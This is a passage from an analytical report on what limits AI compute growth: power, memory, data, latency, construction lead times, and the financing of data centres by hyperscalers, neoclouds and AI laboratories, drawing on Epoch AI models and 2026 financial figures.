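A data centre that relies on on-site power needs more generating capacity than it uses. The load from an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and there is no grid to supply power when a generator fails. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, so 50 GW of data centres would need 65 to 85 GW of generators. For this reason, the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily a faster way to power data centres at scale.

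Research firms that sell databases and forecasts of on-site power projects have an interest in making this market look large. Turbine makers' production plans may also be overstated, because the companies want customers and investors to believe they can deliver. Counts of sites where construction has begun are more reliable, though they leave out recent orders for equipment that a developer could install quickly.

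### Is power or memory the tighter limit?

Power was probably not the main limit on the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it had been, unsold chips would have accumulated and demand for their parts would have fallen. Nvidia reportedly had unsold H200s, but they amounted to only 3% to 4% of all the AI compute sold by then. Memory manufacturers had sold out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and their customers were signing contracts years ahead, which they probably would not have done if they had expected to lack power for their chips.

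This evidence has gaps. Nvidia's inventory doesn't include chips that a cloud company has bought but not connected, and cloud companies seldom disclose how many of these they have. A company might also reserve memory several years ahead because it expects power to become easier to get.

Location matters more for power than for memory. A company can ship a memory chip to any data centre in the world, but spare electricity in one region does not help a site in another. Power can therefore be the main constraint in Northern Virginia while memory limits total computing capacity worldwide.

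So far, events in 2026 have fit Epoch AI's prediction better than the view that power will stop the build-out. But the largest data centres belong to companies that succeeded in getting power. A better test would compare planned and actual opening dates for a full list of sites, including abandoned projects.

### How past forecasts have done

In 1999, the energy analysts Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that information technology would use half of US electricity by 2020. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres used about 2% in 2018. Computers, phones and networks outside data centres used more, but the total never came close to half.

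Part of the error was that Huber and Mills started from too high a figure. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory calculated soon afterwards that the pair had overstated the internet's electricity use in 1999 about eightfold. The larger lesson is that efficiency gains can offset much of the growth in computing. Electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the energy per computation, and although computing grew enormously after 1999, the energy per computation fell almost as fast.

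The same mistake would greatly affect a forecast for AI. Training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year rises about 1,850-fold in five years. If chip efficiency and the length of training runs stayed the same, a 0.1 GW run would become a 185 GW run. Improving efficiency by 40% a year would reduce this to 34 GW, and also making runs 15% longer each year would reduce it to 17 GW.

Electricity demand can grow even as AI becomes more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. This was because people used AI more often and for tasks that need more energy. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Forecasters can therefore predict total demand better from total compute and chip efficiency than from the energy needed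 for a fixed task.

Recent forecasts have been more accurate, though over much shorter periods. RAND's forecast that AI data centres would need about 21 GW in 2025 falls within the 18 to 24 GW needed for the chips that were probably running, but below the 30 GW needed for all the chips sold. The IEA's projection of data centre demand for 2025 was also close to the actual growth of 17%. A one-year forecast is an easy test, because most of the data centres that would use electricity in 2025 were already built or under construction when the IEA made its projection.

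It is too early to judge the forecast of 4 to 16 GW for a single training run, but growth in the largest data centres gives an early indication. Epoch AI finds that the highest power capacity at any one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This is growth of 2.3 times a year, near the bottom of the range of 2.2 to 2.9 times on which the forecast is based.

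## Combining several limits and lead times in one forecast

A company can train a larger model only if it has enough chips, electricity and data at the same time. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030 and took the lowest estimate, about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In late 2025, it used a second method, based on how long companies need to build at ever larger scales, which moved the first trillion-dollar stock of compute from about 2030 to 2035. Later evidence suggests that the 2024 forecast assumed too many chips and too long a duration for a single training run. OpenAI's spending plans for 2026 exceed what the lead-time method implies.

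### The lowest of four ceilings

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It gives four ceilings, each with an 80% interval:

| Limit | What would be available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
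| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays in the calculation) | not a quantity | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate shows how the method works. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring them to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would get about 8 GW.

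Epoch AI converted power into compute by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long, so the larger run would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW.

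Every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a probability distribution and simulated the results. It also correlated some of the numbers. For example, fast growth in chip production tends to go with fast growth in power capacity, because the same investment would pay for both.

These links between limits affect the forecast. Suppose two limits each have a 50% chance of allowing a run of a certain size. The chance that both allow it is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always move together. With a rank correlation of 0.5, the value Epoch AI used for growth in chips and power, it is about 34%. Taking the lowest of the central estimates would therefore be too optimistic.

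Epoch AI concluded that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the tightest limit and chips the next. A run of that size would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is almost exactly where fourfold annual growth would lead. The model tests whether the trend was physically possible, but not whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need chips costing about $200 billion.

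### When data runs out

The data ceiling uses two standard approximations. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the second formula is a rule of thumb for getting the most from a given amount of compute:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

tokens = 20 × parameters

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a compute-optimal model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these rules give compute = 0.3 × tokens², so twice as much data supports a run four times as large. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which by this formula is enough for a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens.

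Images and video might each add as much data as text, which would triple the total and allow a training run about ten times as large. But nobody knows how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to. Epoch AI's estimates range from 2 to 290, which helps explain why the top of the data range is more than 3,000 times the bottom.

The ceiling excludes synthetic data, which could raise it but would require more compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model generates training data for a successor that will use ten times as much training compute. To make the data good enough, the older model uses ten times the usual compute on each answer. Generating the data then takes about as much compute as training on it, so the project needs twice as much compute in total, and therefore more chips.

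Using compute to generate training data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If the checks are poor, using more compute may not improve the data much, and models trained mostly on that data could get worse.

### The latency limit

Adding chips can't speed up training indefinitely, because some of the steps have to happen in order. Developers divide the training data into batches. Chips can process all the tokens in a batch at once, but the model has to finish one batch before it starts the next, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in sequence. This sets a minimum training time:

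minimum time = delay per layer × number of layers × (tokens ÷ batch size)

A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers, train on 14 quadrillion tokens and use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. If each layer adds a delay of 120 microseconds, a batch takes at least 0.11 seconds. With 60 million tokens per batch, there are 233 million batches, so training takes more than nine months, however many chips the company has.

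Communication is slower between servers than within one, which lowers the maximum size of a training run. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range for that maximum is 15 times the size of the run it considered feasible by 2030.

Larger batches would mean fewer training steps, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them further hardly improves each step. Epoch AI took its batch size of 60 million tokens from speculation about GPT-4. Its later article *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates from newer experiments to estimate a useful batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a very large dataset. Batches of that size would raise the ceiling in the example nearly 100 times. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million tokens.

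### Training one model at many sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place can train a model at several data centres. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange their results and make the same update to every copy before starting the next batch. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this distributed training when a central organisation coordinates the work.

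Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run of this kind uses 23 data centres in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. They are near gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each. The design allows about 5 seconds for the sites to process a batch and a quarter of a second for them to exchange data.

Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through that much fibre. Sending the updates for a 72-trillion-parameter model takes roughly another 200 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. A 100-day run would then take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

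Money and delay are therefore minor drawbacks. Each added link can fail, and software has to coordinate the sites and recover from faults. The company also needs permits in many states, and a future training method might need more communication than the network can handle. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites as long as they can get the power, and to spread their training runs across sites mainly at scales above 10 GW.

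Companies already seem to be preparing for this. Nvidia has tested the approach with two data centres 1,000 km apart. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre. New training algorithms may also reduce the need for fast links. According to Kryś and colleagues, some cut communication between chips by a factor of 1,000 or more.

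In the ceiling model, a single campus could support a training run of at most about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10³⁰ for several sites. Spreading a run across sites relaxes only the local power limit, because it doesn't increase the number of chips or the country's total power supply.

### What later evidence changes

The ceiling model's most doubtful assumption is that a company would use about 80% of its chips for one training run. Epoch AI reasoned that if training compute quadrupled every year, serving the previous year's models would take about a fifth of the total. But a year later, it reported that inference had been taking 60% to 80% of compute.

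OpenAI's spending also suggests a much smaller share for training. If final runs take 10% of R&D compute, and R&D takes half of all compute, final runs use 5% of a year's total. Even if a single two-month run used all of that, it would occupy only about 30% of the company's chips while it lasted.

The model also allowed training runs of two to nine months, whereas leading runs have settled at around two months. Shorter runs greatly lower the ceiling that power sets on training compute. A 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and in 100 days it would reach only about 7 × 10²⁸.

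Other assumptions turned out too cautious. Epoch AI expected energy efficiency to improve by 28% a year, but for leading chips it has improved by about 40%. Over six years, the faster rate would give 1.7 times as much computation per watt. The model's assumptions about chip production and speed imply that new compute would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is 2.7-fold, near the top of that range.

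We can use the later figures to update the chip ceiling roughly. If purchases of compute grow 2.2-fold a year, total sales will rise from 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 to about 560 million by the end of 2029. If one company has 15% of these, the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's share in 2025, and uses 30% of its chips for a training run, the run will have 25 million H100e. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 10²⁹ FLOP in two months, about a ninth of the 2024 model's central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹.

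The updated ceiling is much lower mainly because the training run gets fewer chips for less time. A company that badly wanted a larger model could pause other work and train for six months, so the lower figure reflects current habits more than a physical limit.

Epoch AI's ranking of the limits also looks doubtful, because memory for AI chips has so far constrained the world's compute more than power has.

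### How lead times grow with scale

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in late 2025, argue that compute growth will slow because larger expansions take longer to build. The returns on a thousandfold expansion are too uncertain for investors to pay for it all at once, so they are more likely to fund one step, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. The longer each step takes, the longer they wait before making that decision.

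Edelman and Ho estimate the lead time at each level of investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
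| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A small buyer can use chips that a cloud company already has, but a very large buyer needs more chips than existing factories can make and has to wait for new equipment or a new factory. Equipment from ASML takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and factories need more time to install it and reach a good yield. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for planning and permits.

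The lead time rises from almost nothing for an investment of $30 million to four or five years for one of $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases. Edelman and Ho's rule is therefore that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

### Why the delay grows to five years

Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the 67-fold increase needed to reach $1 trillion would take 5.3 years, until around 2030. They predict a delay of about five years, to 2035, but the rule of one extra year per tenfold increase seems to add only 1.8 years, since 67-fold is about 1.8 tenfold increases.

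The delay is longer because each step has to wait for the one before it. Edelman and Ho don't spell out their calculation, but a simple version gives a similar result. Suppose each step increases compute 2.2-fold and originally takes a year. By their rule, each step also adds log₁₀ 2.2, or 0.34 years, to the lead time. Adding up the growing delays gives this approximate formula for the time needed to complete n steps:

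years = n + 0.17 × n²

| Compute stock | Years at a constant pace | Years with growing lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $33 billion | 1 | 1.2 |
| $73 billion | 2 | 2.7 |
| $160 billion | 3 | 4.5 |
| $351 billion | 4 | 6.7 |
| $773 billion | 5 | 9.3 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 10.2 |

The fifth step alone takes about two and a half years, and everything after it starts late because the earlier steps were late too.

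The delays don't accumulate this way if companies overlap their projects. A company that places a larger order every year, without waiting for the previous one to pay off, would reach $1 trillion at most about 1.8 years late. OpenAI's Stargate project looks more like this, with several large sites under construction while only one is operating.

The delay also depends on the rule that lead times grow by one year per tenfold increase. Edelman and Ho consider growth of only four months plausible. In the calculation above, this would cut the delay from almost five years to 1.6 years.

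### The lead-time method in 2026

The formula implies that OpenAI's compute investment would grow about twofold in the first year instead of 2.2-fold. But in May, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reported a spending plan that would bring faster growth than that, even after accounting for the rise in chip rental prices.

This counts against a slowdown as early as 2026, but one year is a weak test of a forecast for 2035. Cloud companies started work on many of the data centres that opened in 2026 well before that year. OpenAI rents most of its chips, so how long it waits depends on what others have already built. Anthropic likewise avoided a years-long wait by renting Colossus 1 from SpaceX.

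Once the leading labs have most of the world's chips, they will be less able to avoid long lead times by renting. OpenAI's plans imply slower growth in 2027, which is at least the direction Edelman and Ho predict.

Some companies also build much faster than the table suggests. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Edelman and Ho give one to two years as typical. At larger scales, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The 1-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

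Epoch AI starts counting when construction begins, so these figures leave out much of the time spent on finance, permits and finding land. The fastest projects are also a poor guide to the rest. SynMax, which sells construction tracking data, counted over 30 GW of US projects that developers had announced for 2026, but now expects only about 10 GW to open that year.

If other companies could match xAI's speed, the lead times in the middle rows of the table would be shorter. A new chip factory would still take just as long, so faster data centre construction would help only until chips ran short.

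### What the two methods leave out

Neither method handles substitution between inputs well. A company short of power can train for longer, and one short of data can train a larger model on the same data, though with smaller gains. The ceiling model is meant to allow for longer runs when power or chips are scarce, but its published table gives run length a positive correlation with growth in power and chip production, which would make runs longer when these are plentiful. Either the table is missing minus signs or the simulation does the opposite of what Epoch AI intended.

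Epoch AI calculated that by 2030, building and running enough power plants for a company's chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. AI companies might well pay that for more power, but the ceiling model limits them to what utilities and analysts were already forecasting. The lead-time method similarly assigns one wait to each scale, however much a buyer would pay to shorten it. Edelman and Ho acknowledge there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

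Higher prices can also slow growth. Edelman and Ho measure compute in dollars, and when memory gets more expensive, a trillion dollars buys fewer chips.

Limits that can tighten together are harder to include. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies could cancel chip orders, power plants and data centres in the same year. The ceiling model links growth in chips to growth in power but omits investment decisions, so it can't represent such a collapse. A single project can also be stalled by one failure. Epoch AI lists finance, equipment and political opposition as risks to Stargate, and a problem with any one of them can leave the rest of a site's investment idle.

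Compute and data could also run short at the same time. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, forecasts that after 2027–2029 training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than it does now, and developers will have no more natural text to add. At that pace, an increase in compute as large as the one since ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years instead of about six. Synthetic data could replace the missing text, but developers would need extra compute to produce it when compute is already harder to get.

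## Forecasting whether the money will be available

Companies can relieve a shortage of chips or electricity only if someone pays for the new factories and power plants. Hyperscalers used to cover most of their AI spending with profits from other businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta spent more than their businesses brought in, so further growth in AI spending depends more on lenders, shareholders and suppliers. UBS still expects AI capital spending to rise by 40% in 2027. Strong companies could raise very large sums in late 2026, but some weaker ones faced much higher interest rates. AI revenue was also far below what the new data centres will eventually have to earn.

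### Who pays whom

Customers pay AI laboratories, the laboratories pay cloud companies for compute, and the cloud companies pay the suppliers of chips and buildings. Many of these companies spend more than they receive, and investors cover the difference.

AI laboratories raise money by selling shares. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) adds that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. All six earn money when AI companies use more compute, so they were helping to finance a customer. Amazon and Google not only own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power but also resell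 its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

Neoclouds fund themselves mostly by borrowing. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has about $50 billion of debt, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. Some of it is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. CoreWeave's chips and long-term customer contracts serve as collateral. Carlyle, which manages such funds, estimates that private credit might have to finance about $1 trillion of AI compute, more than half of all the money private credit funds now manage.

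A hypothetical example shows how a shortfall spreads. A laboratory has agreed to pay a neocloud $10 billion a year. Each year the neocloud spends $3 billion on electricity and staff and owes its lenders $6 billion, which leaves $1 billion. If the laboratory's sales disappoint and it pays only $7 billion, the neocloud is $2 billion short. It cancels its next order of chips. If the chip supplier guaranteed the neocloud's debt, it loses that sale and also has to cover the missing payments. Lenders then charge other neoclouds higher interest, even those whose customers still pay in full.

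CoreWeave has several of these links. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports contracts worth $35 billion with Meta and around $22 billion with OpenAI. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips, has invested in it, and has agreed that until April 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell.

Physical delays can set off the same chain of events. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) warn that if enough projects stall while waiting for power or equipment, investors may start to doubt that revenue will arrive in time. The delays would then lead to a shortage of funding.

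### Capex forecasts for 2026 to 2028

In November 2026, UBS raised its forecasts of total AI capex to $1 trillion for 2026 and $1.4 trillion for 2027, and added a first estimate of $1.5 trillion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Other forecasts for the same years look very different, mainly because they count different things:

| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
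| UBS, November | AI capex of hyperscalers, neoclouds and others | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Analysts' average, August | All capex of five hyperscalers | $0.80 trillion | over $1 trillion | – |
| Goldman Sachs, April | AI chips, data centres and power | $0.77 trillion | $1.01 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| Gartner, November | AI servers only | $0.53 trillion | $0.96 trillion | – |
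| Gartner, November | All AI infrastructure | $1.57 trillion | $2.4 trillion | – |
| Gartner, November | All spending on AI | $2.75 trillion | $4.05 trillion | – |

The second row comes from an analysis by the financial magazine Barron's, which Mint (2026) republished. It covers capex by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, including capex unrelated to AI. UBS attributes 80% of its total to the same group with SpaceX in place of Oracle, and 8% to neoclouds. For 2026, those shares would be about $800 billion and $80 billion, so the two sources agree fairly well.

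Lee and Greenbaum's figures are a scenario, not a forecast. To calculate them, Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data centre sales, assume that Nvidia receives 75% of spending on AI computing hardware, and add the cost of the buildings and power that the chips would need.

Estimates of AI spending depend heavily on what they include. The widest total from the research firm Gartner, reported by Asianet Newsable (2026), includes software and services, so adding it to capex would count some of the same money twice. Gartner's infrastructure figure of $1.57 trillion is also broader than UBS's. In October, Gartner had put AI providers' infrastructure spending for 2026 at nearly $1 trillion, so the larger figure must cover more buyers or more equipment.

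UBS's totals imply much slower growth in compute. Capex would rise by 40% in 2027 and by only 7% in 2028. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, compute purchases would grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028, compared with 2.7-fold in 2025. Rising memory prices could reduce the 2027 figure.

### When capex overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs. Subtracting capex gives free cash flow, which a company can save, pay out to shareholders or use to repay debt. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) gives Alphabet's figures for the third quarter of 2026, and Meta (2026) published its own:

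| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $42.3 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capex | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Cash and securities at the end of the quarter | $265.1 billion | $82.5 billion |

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, as it had been in the previous quarter for the first time in the company's 22 years on the stock market. The main cause was capital spending, which had more than doubled in a year. A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale also contributed. During the quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, which together came to more than four times the shortfall.

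These companies could raise capex much faster than their cash flow grew because they started with far more cash flow than capex. Alphabet and Meta no longer have that surplus. If they keep increasing capex faster than cash flow, they will have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

Alphabet can spend more than it brings in for some time. Analysts expect its capex to reach $301 billion in 2027, according to Mint. If operating cash flow stayed at its third-quarter level, with the fine added back, Alphabet would bring in about $190 billion a year, $111 billion less than that capex. Its savings alone could cover the gap for more than two years. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027.

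Meta has less room to spend because it has smaller savings and no established cloud business that could sell its spare capacity. Entrepreneur's *Meta's Stock Just Took an Unexpexted Hit. Here's Why Investors Are Spooked* (2026) reported in the summer that analysts expected Meta to burn more than $20 billion in cash in 2027, based on capex of $174 billion. The investment bank Raymond James thought capex could reach $280 billion, which would raise the cash burn to over $120 billion if operating cash flow stayed the same.

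Investors still accept AI spending by some companies. Alphabet's shares fell 10% after its results, but Microsoft's rose more than 5% on the same day because its free cash flow was positive and higher than analysts expected, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

### Neocloud debt

Lenders' willingness to finance neoclouds changed quickly in 2026. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, for a data centre that CoreWeave will use. CoreWeave's own bonds, also issued in June, paid 9.675%. By mid-October, the price of those bonds had fallen so far that a buyer could earn a 15% yield, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*.

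A higher yield indicates that new borrowing would cost CoreWeave more, though it doesn't change the interest on bonds the company has already sold. The Daily Upside reports that analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $50 billion a year from 2027. If it borrowed all of that at 15% instead of 9.675%, each year's borrowing would add $2.7 billion more to its annual interest bill. That is slightly more than its revenue in its latest reported quarter, which was nearly $2.6 billion.

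Prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, implied a 60% chance that CoreWeave would default. This probably overstates the risk, because sellers of the swaps also charge for bearing it. Some of the investors CNA interviewed thought the market was overreacting. KSL reports that lenders were still willing to finance data centres close to completion, though they wanted higher returns from earlier-stage projects.

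A complete halt in neocloud investment would directly remove only about 8% of UBS's total. The effect on leading laboratories could be larger, because they rent from neoclouds and would have to find the capacity elsewhere.

### The laboratories' revenue

Anthropic's figures come from its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's come from press reports, some of them based on unnamed sources, so they are less reliable:

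| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss | $0.57 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI's third-quarter revenue | about $10 billion | Press reports of an investor presentation |
| OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion | Press reports, partly from an unnamed source |
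| OpenAI's run rate at the end of November | about $50 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI's expected cash burn | $45 billion in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's expected revenue in 2027 | $105 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months is mostly an accounting effect. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes that investors can exchange for its shares, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

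Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, but only $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised $107 billion, enough to pay the first year's bills more than three times. If the remaining payments were spread evenly from the end of that year to 2045, they would come to about $46 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that at its current revenue, but not if it lost its customers.

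OpenAI's position is weaker. Its revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, but it lost more than a dollar for every dollar it earned, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The higher estimate of its loss is from the Financial Times, as quoted in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

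Forecasts that start from a run rate can be badly wrong even before they assume any growth, because the run rate itself is open to dispute. OpenAI's October figure of about $50 billion was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

Continued losses make OpenAI depend on new investors. It raised $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). The full round would cover about half the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI also accepted a lower valuation than it had first sought.

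### How much revenue the spending requires

The revenue that an investment in data centres must earn is roughly:

yearly revenue = capital × (1 ÷ useful life + required return) ÷ margin

Useful life is the number of years before the equipment needs replacing. The required return is the yearly profit investors want, as a share of their capital. The margin is the share of revenue left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, but before paying for the equipment and its financing.

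For $1 trillion of capital, a five-year life, a 10% return and a 60% margin, the result is 1 × (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 0.6, or $0.5 trillion a year. Other values for the useful life and margin give:

| Useful life | 40% margin | 60% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.08 trillion | $0.72 trillion | $0.54 trillion |
| 5 years | $0.75 trillion | $0.50 trillion | $0.38 trillion |
| 7 years | $0.61 trillion | $0.40 trillion | $0.30 trillion |

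The required revenue varies more than threefold across the table. Nobody knows the useful life of current AI chips, because the large fleets are too new. Lee and Greenbaum note that rents for older Nvidia chips are high enough to suggest that the chips last five to six years or more, but the rents could be high because compute is scarce. A glut would lower those rents and shorten the chips' useful life just when revenue was disappointing.

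The formula somewhat overstates the requirement. It applies the 10% return to the full $1 trillion every year, even though the owner gradually recovers the capital. Repaying $1 trillion over five years at 10% interest takes equal yearly payments of $264 billion, which lowers required revenue from $0.5 trillion to $0.44 trillion. Buildings and power equipment also last much longer than chips. In Lee and Greenbaum's scenario, 67% of capex goes to computing hardware, 28% to data centres and 5% to power. If these last 5, 20 and 25 years respectively, the original formula gives $0.42 trillion.

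Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's annual run rate was about $50 billion. The total, about $118 billion, is less than a quarter of the $500 billion needed for one year's capex. Data centre owners receive only what the laboratories spend on compute, which is about $90 billion a year based on Anthropic's latest rate of spending and OpenAI's 2026 budget. Investors fund part of that spending.

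The laboratories don't have to cover the whole amount, because hyperscalers also use AI chips to improve their advertising and serve other cloud customers. But each year's capex adds to the revenue needed. If companies invest the $3.9 trillion that UBS forecasts for 2026 to 2028, under the same assumptions they would need almost $2 trillion of revenue a year once all the equipment is running.

### Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's borrowing

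A company with little revenue can obtain a lot of compute if others lend against its future payments. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, August 2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. In November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in the United States. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

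About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money in about 16 stages, buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If it stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and most of them also have a guarantee from Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs:

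| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid first | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid first | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The 2.75-point difference between A2 and B is the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth, because A2's lenders are also repaid before B's. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Investors lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, so some were willing to rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of its chips.

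Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. The neocloud Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google will cover part of the losses. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders wanted 7.75% interest despite Google's support, perhaps because construction could run late.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading laboratories. The case supports this for companies whose suppliers will guarantee their debts. But most of the money came with a guarantee, and suppliers can't guarantee unlimited debt. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion of debt, and guaranteeing the same proportion would expose suppliers to possible losses of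 about $600 billion.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck in building AI infrastructure. The claim introduces a panel on AI financing with executives from three neoclouds, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both views can be right, since Anthropic can borrow with Broadcom's support while a neocloud with weaker backing must pay far more to borrow. The October sell-off came after Epoch AI's study and hurt neoclouds most. Anthropic's record share sale a month later suggests that it could still raise money.

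### Overinvestment or unmet demand

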